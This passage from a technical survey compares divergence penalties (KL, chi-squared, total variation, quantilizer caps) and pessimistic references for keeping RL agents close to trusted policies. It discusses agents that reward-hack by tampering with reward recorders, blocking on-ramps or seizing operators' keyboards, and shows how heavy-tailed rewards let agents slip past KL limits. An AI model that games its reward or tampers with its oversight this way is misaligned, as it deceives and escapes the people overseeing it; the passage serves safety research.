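More sampling also restarted progress after ProRL had levelled off. Liu and colleagues took the model after 3,000 training steps and raised the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and its coding score from 52.0 to 54.2. Further training with 16 answers raised the scores only to 62.0 and 52.7, but that run was shorter, at 134 hours against 174. With equal computing time, the average advantage of using 512 answers was only 0.33 percentage points. A solution with a probability of one in a thousand appears in 40 per cent of groups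 of 512 answers, compared with 1.6 per cent of groups of 16, but a one-in-a-million solution still appears in only 0.05 per cent of the larger groups.

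## Would a different divergence depend less on the reference's errors?

The penalties in the last few sections were nearly all KL divergences, but designers can measure departure from a reference in other ways, some of which hardly depend on very small reference probabilities. Four alternatives come up often. With P for the agent and Q for the reference:

- The chi-squared divergence is Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1, which is the average of P/Q − 1 over what the agent does.
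- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as mentioned earlier, can't exceed ln 2.
- A cap on P/Q forbids the agent to make anything more than C times as likely as the reference does.

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of bringing about some outcome. The table shows how much that outcome adds to each measure as its reference probability q falls.

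| Measure | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion | q = one in a trillion | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.23 | infinite |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Ratio P/Q | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion | infinite |

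A tenfold error in q changes the KL term by only 0.023 nats, but it changes the chi-squared term and the ratio by a factor of ten. It has almost no effect on total variation or Jensen–Shannon, because they hardly depend on q once q is small. For the same reason, they give nearly the same penalty to a one-in-a-trillion outcome as to a one-in-a-million outcome, even when both probabilities are right.

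The penalty sizes in different rows of the table aren't comparable, because designers multiply each penalty by a weight they choose. We can compare them more fairly by choosing each weight so that an extra reward of 1 is just enough to give the agent an even chance of producing a one-in-a-thousand outcome. The next table shows how much extra reward rarer outcomes then need.

| Penalty | q = one in a thousand | q = one in a million | q = one in a trillion |
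|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | about 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| Square root of chi-squared | 1 | about 32 | about 32,000 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For total variation and the square root of chi-squared, the table gives the reward at which the agent switches straight from the reference's probability to certainty. The table omits a cap because, if C is below 500, no reward is enough even for the one-in-a-thousand outcome.

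Chi-squared deters rare outcomes far more strongly than KL, and underestimating an outcome's probability increases the penalty much more. If a useful solution has a probability of one in a thousand under the trusted policy but the reference assigns it one in a million, the error doubles the reward required under KL and multiplies it by about a thousand under chi-squared. If the reference overestimates a bad outcome's probability by the same factor, the reward required under chi-squared falls by a factor of a thousand, though it may still be much higher than under KL.

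Other divergences fall between these extremes. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a family called α-divergences, in which α = 1 gives the KL divergence D(P‖Q) and α = 0 gives the reversed version. For α below 1, putting probability on an outcome that Q excludes adds a finite penalty of 1/(1 − α) per unit of probability. With α = 0.9, a 1 per cent chance of such an outcome adds 0.1. If Q instead gives the outcome a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 0.056, and at one in a trillion it is 0.089. The penalty still grows as the outcome becomes less likely under Q, but it levels off towards 0.1.

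They tested the family on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes formal mathematical proofs. They measured divergence from a target distribution, the base policy with all its wrong proofs removed, so every wrong proof had a target probability of zero. Models trained with low values of α proved more of the test theorems at least once in 256 attempts, while those trained with values near 1 succeeded more often on a single attempt. These action-level results concern variety and accuracy, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the target's probabilities are wrong.

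### A cap on the ratio

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, cap P/Q. A quantilizer ranks the reference's actions by reward and picks at random, in the reference's proportions, from a top fraction such as the best 1 per cent. Every action in that 1 per cent becomes 100 times as likely as under the reference, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. No agent can expect more reward under a cap of 100, because the way to maximise reward is to raise the highest-scoring actions to the cap first. Cohen and colleagues describe the approach as closely related to KL regularisation.

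The cap limits the damage from a wrong reward. If the reference gives an action a probability of one in a million, the policy can't raise it above one in ten thousand, however high the reward. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, overrating the same action by 2 multiplies its odds by about 485 million.

However, an error in the reference changes the maximum probability the cap allows by the same factor. If the true probability is one in a billion and the reference says one in a million, the agent may take the action a thousand times as often as the designers intended. A cap also prevents the agent from becoming reliable at anything the reference rarely does. If the reference finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, an agent with a cap of 100 could find it at most once in ten thousand. The cap also has to cover a whole course of action, because a cap of 2 on each of 20 steps lets the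 full sequence become about a million times as likely.

### Total variation and the highest-scoring action

Errors in tiny reference probabilities barely affect total variation. But Cohen and colleagues object to using it, and their objection applies even if the reference is perfect. It is based on a theorem that when an agent maximises its expected utility subject to a limit on total variation from the reference, only actions that are optimal for that utility become more likely than under the reference.

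For example, suppose a trusted technician makes a routine repair 99 per cent of the time and a more careful repair 1 per cent of the time. The routine repair earns a reward of 0.5 and the careful one earns 0.8. Tampering with the device that records the reward would earn 1, but the technician never does it. Under a limit of 0.1, the agent can move 10 percentage points of probability from one action to another. Each point moved uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent moves all 10 from the routine repair, which has the lowest reward, to tampering, which has the highest, and leaves the careful repair at 1 per cent.

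KL divergence would rule out tampering here, because the reference gives it zero probability. If the reference gave it a probability of one in a trillion, a 10 per cent chance of tampering would add 2.4 nats to the divergence. The agent would have to weigh that against making careful repairs more often, which would add much less. This is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL, even though they proved that drastic behaviour can incur only a small KL penalty when the reference is Bayesian.

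The theorem matters only if the highest-scoring behaviour is bad, which is the situation the penalty is supposed to guard against. A limit on total variation still bounds the danger, since training under a limit of 0.1 can add at most 10 percentage points to the probability of any disaster. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the limit bounds the improvement in expected reward by the same number. Designers who accept at most one extra chance in a million of a disaster can then gain at most a millionth of the reward scale from training.

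### A guarantee based on chi-squared

The strongest argument for chi-squared comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who derive a guarantee about the true reward. They call the reward used in training a proxy, and assume that it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. P and Q are now occupancy measures, so the result concerns states as well as actions. They prove that

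true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(P‖Q) ) ].

Each gain is the agent's average reward minus the base policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy.

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and define the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. This error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from Q to P changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under Q times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The agent's average error is therefore at most √(1 − r²) times √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

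If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. An agent that improves the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must then improve the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. This guarantee is a reason to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. If an agent can't raise the bound above zero, it can always use the base policy instead.

The bound uses the base policy's actual frequencies, so it gives no protection against a wrong q. Suppose the agent gives 1 per cent probability to a state whose true reference probability is one in a billion, and this raises the proxy by 10 standard deviations. If the reference wrongly puts the probability at one in a million, the computed bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 5 standard deviations. With the correct probability, the bound is about −225, so it guarantees no improvement.

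The guarantee applies only if the agent never reaches a state and action that the base policy never reaches, so it doesn't cover outcomes that are unprecedented in the strict sense. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that if every improvement on the base policy requires reaching such a state and action, no permitted policy can raise the bound above zero. They also construct cases in which a policy within the base policy's support is better under both rewards, but the bound still can't become positive. In other cases, maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. They found no general condition that distinguishes these two kinds of case and relied on experiments.

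They also prove that penalties on action distributions offer no comparable guarantee, for any of a broad class of divergences. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small probability of leaving a good state at each step and can never return. A second policy is twice as likely to leave at each step. If the probabilities are 1 and 2 per cent, the two action distributions differ by only 0.004 nats of KL divergence at each step in that state. With future rewards discounted by 1 per cent a step, the second policy spends a third less of its discounted time there. The faulty reward favours leaving, so the second policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward. The counterexample doesn't show that trained agents usually find such policies.

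### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both the choice of divergence and the level at which it applies. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars could raise the average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy reward left out the political cost of lockdowns. The glucose controller's faulty reward gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A chatbot received its reward from a small learned model, while a larger one served as the true reward. In a small gridworld, a robot that watered tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered.

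The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy rows use states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
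| Action-level chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action level | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action level | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

In glucose control, changing the divergence mattered far less than moving the penalty from actions to occupancy. Chi-squared was far better than KL only in the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. The same kind of penalty gave results in traffic that varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22.6.

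How much improvement a penalty prevents also depends on the task. The best penalised glucose controller closed 86 per cent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while the best penalised pandemic policy closed 21 per cent.

The figures are for the best penalty weight in each case. Designers who can't see the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way, although the chi-squared and occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of weights. The experiments also don't test errors in the reference directly. The researchers could run the base policy in a simulator as often as they liked, so they didn't need to guess how a group of people would have behaved.

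### States that the base policy never reached

Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the occupancy ratio P/Q, because nobody can compute it exactly in a large environment. They trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. For each state and action it returns a number d, which would equal ln(P/Q) if training were perfect. The KL version of the penalty uses d, and the chi-squared version uses exp(d).

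For a state that the agent reaches and the base policy never does, the correct value of d is infinite. The discriminator's loss on such a state is ln(1 + exp(−d)), which keeps falling as d rises and never reaches a minimum. A real network outputs a finite value, which implies a reference probability above zero for the state. That value depends on how long the network trains, any limit on its output, and how closely the state resembles states that the base policy did reach.

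The result can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how long to train. Suppose the output for that one state could change independently of the others, and training used plain gradient descent. Then exp(d) would grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Ten times as much training would add about 2.3 to d, which would raise the KL penalty by about 2.3 nats and multiply the state's contribution to chi-squared by ten. In a real network the outputs aren't independent, and a new state that looks like a familiar one may get a low d even if its consequences are very different.

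The discriminator therefore has an unplanned smoothing effect. Chi-squared divergence has the better guarantee, but it is also the one that exaggerates the discriminator's errors.

### When no penalty weight works

Occupancy penalties look less favourable in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, whose search for a workable penalty weight often failed. The researchers compared three fixed policies in four gridworlds. The safe policy, which served as the reference, was trained in a version of the world with no opportunity to cheat. The hacking policy was trained on the faulty reward, and the intended policy on the true one.

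Write J for a policy's average faulty reward, D for its divergence from the safe policy and λ for the penalty weight. The intended policy beats the safe one if

λ < (J_intended − J_safe) / D_intended.

If the hacking policy lies further from the safe policy than the intended one does, the intended policy beats it when

λ > (J_hacking − J_intended) / (D_hacking − D_intended).

Suppose the rewards are 10 for the safe policy, 20 for the intended one and 40 for the hacking one, and the intended policy's divergence is 2. The first condition requires λ below 5. If the hacking policy's divergence is 8, any λ between 3.3 and 5 works. If that divergence is 3, the second condition requires λ above 20, so no λ works. No λ works either if the hacking policy has the higher faulty reward and is at least as close to the safe policy as the intended one is.

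The researchers repeated the test with ten random seeds, two divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. One applied a softmax to the actions' estimated values, and the other took a random action 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often a suitable weight existed.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
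| Softmax, square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 per cent random, square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 per cent random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the divergence helped little. In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, neither divergence ever worked. The failure may be unrelated to errors in q, because the intended policy itself differs greatly from the safe one.

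Zero probabilities may also have affected some of these results. The researchers estimated each occupancy measure from 1,000 runs, and their description of the test omits how they treated states the safe policy never visited. Without smoothing, an intended policy that used such a state would have an infinite divergence and fail at every weight.

Laidlaw and colleagues' success in a similar tomato gridworld doesn't contradict the test's result. They measured whether a penalised agent improved on its base policy, which it can do without becoming the intended policy. The test compares only three fixed policies, so the best policy under the penalty might be a fourth that cheats little and still improves on the safe one. The two projects also used different reference policies, which alone could change the outcome.

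### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also fail when every reference probability is right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true value and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for stock-market losses. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy can get a very high reward while being no more useful than the reference.

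The method is to produce extreme rewards very occasionally. Suppose the reference exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the agent raises that probability to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average reward.

| Reward threshold t | Reference probability | Agent's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10⁻⁹ | 1 per cent | 0.15 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
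| One million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 100 million |
| One billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00000001 | 100 billion |

The rarer event adds less to the KL divergence because the agent causes it less often, even though its reference probability is far lower. If the reference had a light tail, exceeding t with probability exp(−t), the same manoeuvre would add about 10 nats to the divergence at every threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of a light-tailed reward.

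A bounded reward would prevent this failure. Correcting the reference wouldn't help, because the reference in the table is already exact. Moving the penalty from actions to outcomes wouldn't help either, since Kwa and colleagues note that KL penalties on occupancy measures have the same weakness. A wrong q needs a different repair, because it can make the penalty for a useful outcome prohibitively large even when the reward is perfect.

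Chi-squared resists this manoeuvre. By the inequality in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, the average reward can't rise by more than its standard deviation under the reference times √χ². This limit fails if the standard deviation is infinite. With a reference tail of 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence in the example falls to 0.1 at a threshold of one million and keeps falling. A cap on P/Q still works as long as the reward has a finite average. But the measures that best withstand errors in the reward also depend most on q. Both protections rely on the reference's probabilities far out in the tail, such as the 10⁻¹⁸ in the table, which no set of observations could check.

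Quantilizers have a related problem if the top fraction is very small. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random, in the reference's proportions, from everything that scores above a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the reference's own average, because the highest scorers are there due to large errors in their favor. They call this loss of all improvement "catastrophic". The theorem doesn't imply that the agent does worse than the reference, though it could if large errors tended to accompany harm.

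If the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the two are independent in practice, because earlier experiments found that true quality eventually fell as models optimised a learned reward.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers. On 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that an agent could use 1 per cent of the time with a divergence of 13.35 nats. This would raise average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for that much divergence. However, that divergence is for one exact string, and using a whole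 class of similar strings would require less. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

Rewards tied to money or other real-world quantities may have heavier tails. Clipping the reward removes the tail, but a trading program would then receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The right-or-wrong rewards common in mathematics training are already bounded, so this failure can't occur there.

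## Can a reference be built that charges sensibly for novelty?

Changing the divergence doesn't correct a wrong probability in the reference, so designers may want to repair the reference. One simple repair is to mix in a broad distribution, which lowers the penalty for outcomes that the reference underrates. Another is to use the lowest probability that any of several plausible models assigns to each outcome, which raises the penalty for outcomes that a single model may overrate.

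### A floor under every probability

Let B be a broad distribution that gives every outcome some probability, and let ε be a small share. The repaired reference is

Q′(x) = (1 − ε) · Q(x) + ε · B(x).

If ε is 0.1 per cent and B gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, Q′ gives it at least one in a billion. An agent that makes the outcome certain then incurs a penalty of at most 20.7 nats, even if Q gave it zero probability. The penalty for familiar behaviour hardly changes, because no agent's penalty can rise by more than 0.001 nats.

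Such a floor could help robots whose reference networks are too narrow. In the earlier example, a reference with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave a penalty of 1,297 nats for an action half a unit from its mean. Mixing in 0.1 per cent of a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to at most 8.8 nats. Unlike a Gaussian-process reference, the mixture is equally broad everywhere, so it also lowers the penalty close to the demonstrations, where the network's narrow distribution was justified.

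The same floor limits the penalty for a catastrophe. If the penalty is 20.7 nats, an extra reward of 2.1 is enough to offset the penalty for making the catastrophe certain at β = 0.1, and 0.21 is enough at β = 0.01. The total can be lower, because B is another prior measure over unseen outcomes. If disasters of all kinds make up 1 per cent of B, an agent that causes some disaster, in the proportions B assigns, incurs a penalty of at most 11.5 nats. Designers can leave a command they know is destructive out of B, but they can't do this for disasters that nobody has thought of, so the repair suits a simulator much better than a power station.

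### The lowest of several predictions

The opposite repair makes sense when overrating a dangerous act is the worse error. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It starts, like the Bayesian mixture discussed earlier, with many models of the demonstrator and a weight for each. At every step it then does four things:

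1. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier models, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these plausible models gives it.
3. It adds up these minimum probabilities. The total is less than 1 whenever the models disagree.
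4. It picks an action with the minimum probabilities, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose four models of a plant operator have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model with the lowest weight assigns probability 1 to the operator opening a new valve. With α = 0.05, that model drops out.

| Action | Model A (0.60) | Model B (0.30) | Model C (0.09) | Minimum | Ordinary mixture of all four |
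|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.825 |
| Slow the plant down | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.147 |
| Open the new valve | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.40 | – |

Under the ordinary mixture, an agent that always opens the valve incurs a penalty of only 3.6 nats. Under the minimum, the penalty is infinite, because two plausible models assign zero probability to the operator opening it. A single odd hypothesis can make the penalty for an action small in a mixture, but the minimum uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. It therefore withstands programs of the form "imitate people until something new happens, then maximise reward". Such a program may well be among the plausible models, but it can't raise a probability that another plausible model puts at zero.

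In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues use this imitator as the reference in a KL penalty on actions. The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true model of the trusted policy is among the plausible ones, the minimum can't exceed the trusted policy's own probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

D(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ D(agent ‖ trusted policy).

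An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted people. The two-coin example showed that this isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

Even a KL penalty measured against the exact trusted policy leaves an agent a lot of room. If the trusted people would cause some disaster once in a trillion times, a total limit of 10 nats lets the agent cause it 39 per cent of the time. The limit completely rules out only what the trusted people would never do.

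### What the guarantee assumes

The true model of the demonstrator must be on the list of models at the start. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough but don't prove it.

The designers must also set α low enough. If w is the true model's starting weight and α is less than δw, the true model stays on the plausible list for ever with probability at least 1 − δ. With a starting weight of one in a million, 99 per cent confidence requires an α below one in 100 million. Nobody knows w in advance, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it. They note, however, that a period of pure demonstration before the imitator starts acting would usually raise the true model's weight a great deal.

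A small α keeps more models on the list, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all time has an expected value of at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Because the bound is finite, requests must become rare, but they need not stop. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first 100 million.

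The bound is useless as a forecast of how often people will have to help. In a toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of her tastes, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, and the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client left. The example is favourable, since the true model was on the list and every model had the same simple form.

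Agents that never ask for help incur a penalty even when they do nothing unusual. In the valve example, the minimum probabilities add up to 0.6, so an agent that always acts for itself incurs at least 0.51 nats at that step, or at least 51 nats over a hundred such steps. If the models disagree completely, every action has a minimum probability of zero, and the penalty is infinite whichever action the agent takes. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to decline to act, ideally with a human on hand to take over.

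### An agent that respects precedent

An earlier result applies the same caution to predictions about the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a reward-maximising agent that has no divergence penalty but can hand any decision to a trusted mentor. The agent considers only its most probable models of the world, taking enough of them to cover a fixed share of its belief, say 99 per cent. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score. It tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than that score, and it always defers if every plan scores zero.

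Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, such an agent never causes an event E for the first time. E can be any class of histories that a program of limited complexity could recognise, so the result covers both actions and their observed consequences. Designers need to know how complex E is, but they don't have to define E.

For the true model of the world there is a twin that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The two make identical predictions until that moment, so no amount of ordinary experience lowers the twin's weight relative to the original. If the agent's collection covers enough of its belief, it must include the twin. Any plan that brings about E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor. Let w be the true model's starting weight and c the twin's weight as a fraction of it. The probability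 that the agent never breaks the precedent itself is at least

1 − (1 − s)/(c · w).

The twin resembles the programs that made the divergence penalty for drastic behaviour small under a Bayesian reference, but this agent, like Ebtekar and Cohen's, treats the predicted change as a danger to avoid.

For complicated events, the required caution is extreme. If the twin takes 30 more bits to describe than the true model, c is about one in a billion. With w at one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee then requires the agent's models to cover all but about one part in 10¹⁴ of its belief. The theorem concerns actions that cause E immediately. It could be applied to delayed effects by treating "this action will probably lead to E next year" as the event, but a program may need far more computation to recognise that event.

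The agent still learns to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It does better in one example, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however cautious it is. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long any of this takes.

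### What the rule forbids along with disasters

The proof does not require E to be bad. "The first patient cured of this disease" and "the clock reaches step one million" each have a twin model that predicts zero reward afterwards, just as "the first city without power" does. At step one million, every action completes the event, so an agent cautious enough to include this twin calls the mentor for no useful reason. These interruptions eventually become rare because only finitely many events are simple enough to trigger them at a given level of caution.

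The protection can also lapse too easily. Once the mentor has opened a valve, the rule no longer protects against "a valve opens". It may still protect against "a valve opens while the flame is out", but that event takes longer to describe, so the agent needs a higher s for the rule to cover it.

In an AI Alignment Forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of caution we could trust. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for an AI alignment newsletter, doubts in a comment that a method with no information about values can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other techniques. He says a safe setting might make the agent defer all the time.

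Cohen already responds to this worry in the post, arguing that much less caution might prevent the worst behaviour. Suppose the agent considers two explanations of its reward: it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or it depends on which keys somebody presses on a particular keyboard. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent under the second explanation but terrible under the first, so an agent that takes both seriously would rather satisfy the operators, who then press the right keys. This argument is informal, and it works only if the agent gives the first explanation a fair amount of weight.

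### Ensembles and other approximations

Neither the imitator nor the cautious agent is practical with a rich list of models. The obvious substitute is an ensemble. Engineers train a handful of networks separately on the same demonstrations and use the lowest of their probabilities as the reference. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data.

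Ensembles fail when their members share a mistake. If five networks all give a forbidden act a probability of about 1 per cent, taking the lowest estimate still gives about 1 per cent, and the penalty for making the act certain is about 4.6 nats instead of infinite. Shared mistakes are likely because the networks have the same architecture and the same gaps in their data. In the earlier example, averaging five image models barely changed the high likelihoods they gave to unfamiliar pictures of house numbers.

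Independent errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose ten networks' log-probabilities for each token of a 200-token answer vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The lowest of the ten is typically about 0.15 nats below their average, so taking the minimum at every token adds about 31 nats to the penalty for an ordinary answer. An ensemble can therefore penalize familiar text too much while still penalizing a disaster too little if all its members assign that disaster too much probability.

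Some newer work builds the pessimism into the reward model instead of the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the learned reward so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar answers. Language models trained on the ordinary reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on the pessimistic reward did better without it. If that holds more widely, designers could avoid the question of reference probabilities, but they would need a reward model that is pessimistic by the right amount where its estimates are unreliable. The comparison measured the quality of written answers, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

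*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is closer to the mentor approach. Its agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in others, where "familiar" means close to a state where it has already asked a relevant question. The aim is for the agent to avoid irreparable errors almost as well as the mentor does, meaning that its total shortfall over the whole run approaches zero as the planned run gets longer. This is stricter than the usual aim of a small average shortfall.

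Much then depends on how the designers measure distance. A boiler with its gas valve open and its flame out differs from a boiler in normal operation by a single reading. If the measure weights all readings equally, the agent may classify this state as familiar and act without asking.

### Improbable or harmful

Even if designers could find the exact probability of every outcome under the trusted policy, the penalty would be the same for a cure and a catastrophe that were equally rare. In the next table, the trusted people have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing either outcome, and neither appears in the data.

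| Reference | Penalty for the cure (nats) | Penalty for the catastrophe (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the data | infinite | infinite |
| The same, with the 0.1 per cent floor | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Exact probabilities | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Lowest of several models, here one in 10¹⁵ | 34.5 | 34.5 |

Each repair raises or lowers both penalties together. Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the agent doesn't separate them either, because it lowers the penalty for whatever the agent has begun to do.

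A trusted policy assigns low probability both to things people are unwilling to do, such as blacking out a city, and to things they don't know how to do, such as curing a disease. For an agent meant to do what people can't, the penalty is therefore too high in the cases where its help would be most valuable.

### Judging harm separately

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating harm directly. The system keeps a list of plausible theories of the world, chosen by the same α rule as the imitator's models. For each action the agent considers, it finds the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. If the true theory is on the list, the true probability of harm can't be higher than this maximum. An unprecedented cure is allowed as long as no plausible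 theory predicts a probability of harm above the threshold, however unlikely people were to find the cure.

This works only if every theory gives a probability of harm and some process supplies evidence about what harm is. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work. They also point out that no amount of data collected while the instruments work can distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "the instruments have recorded harm". With a small enough α, both theories remain under consideration. If the true theory counts tampering with the instruments as harm, the system can then flag the first attempt to tamper.

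They tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm pays a random reward whose average depends on hidden settings, and the machine explodes if a payment is too large, ending the game. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each version of the safeguard. With α close to 0, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had an even chance of exploding. At values in between, it did no better overall than a simpler safeguard that averaged the theories' predictions.

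The formal guarantee applies only at very cautious, small values of α. The machine had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. Small risks also add up. If every action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, exactly at the threshold, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93 per cent, even when the safeguard uses the true probabilities.

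### Asking people about novelty

Designers can also have the agent ask people whether a new outcome would be harmful. The reference then only has to detect that an outcome is new, which is easier than setting a sensible penalty for it. But the number of questions depends on how finely the designers describe outcomes. With the earlier record of 1,000 observations, about 5 per cent of further outcomes would be new. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day would ask about 500 questions daily.

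People who approve a plan have to foresee its effects. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never happen to take those actions alone. In their scheme, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of reviewing the agent's plan. This is safer, but a mentor who doesn't know how to make the cure will never choose the steps that produce it. If people reviewed the agent's plans instead, they could approve its idea for the cure, provided they understood it.

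An approved outcome also needs different treatment from an observed one. If the designers add it to the record, it becomes one observation in 1,001, and making it certain still incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. For approval to make a real difference, they have to exempt the outcome from the penalty or reduce the penalty for it by hand.

### Putting harm into the prior

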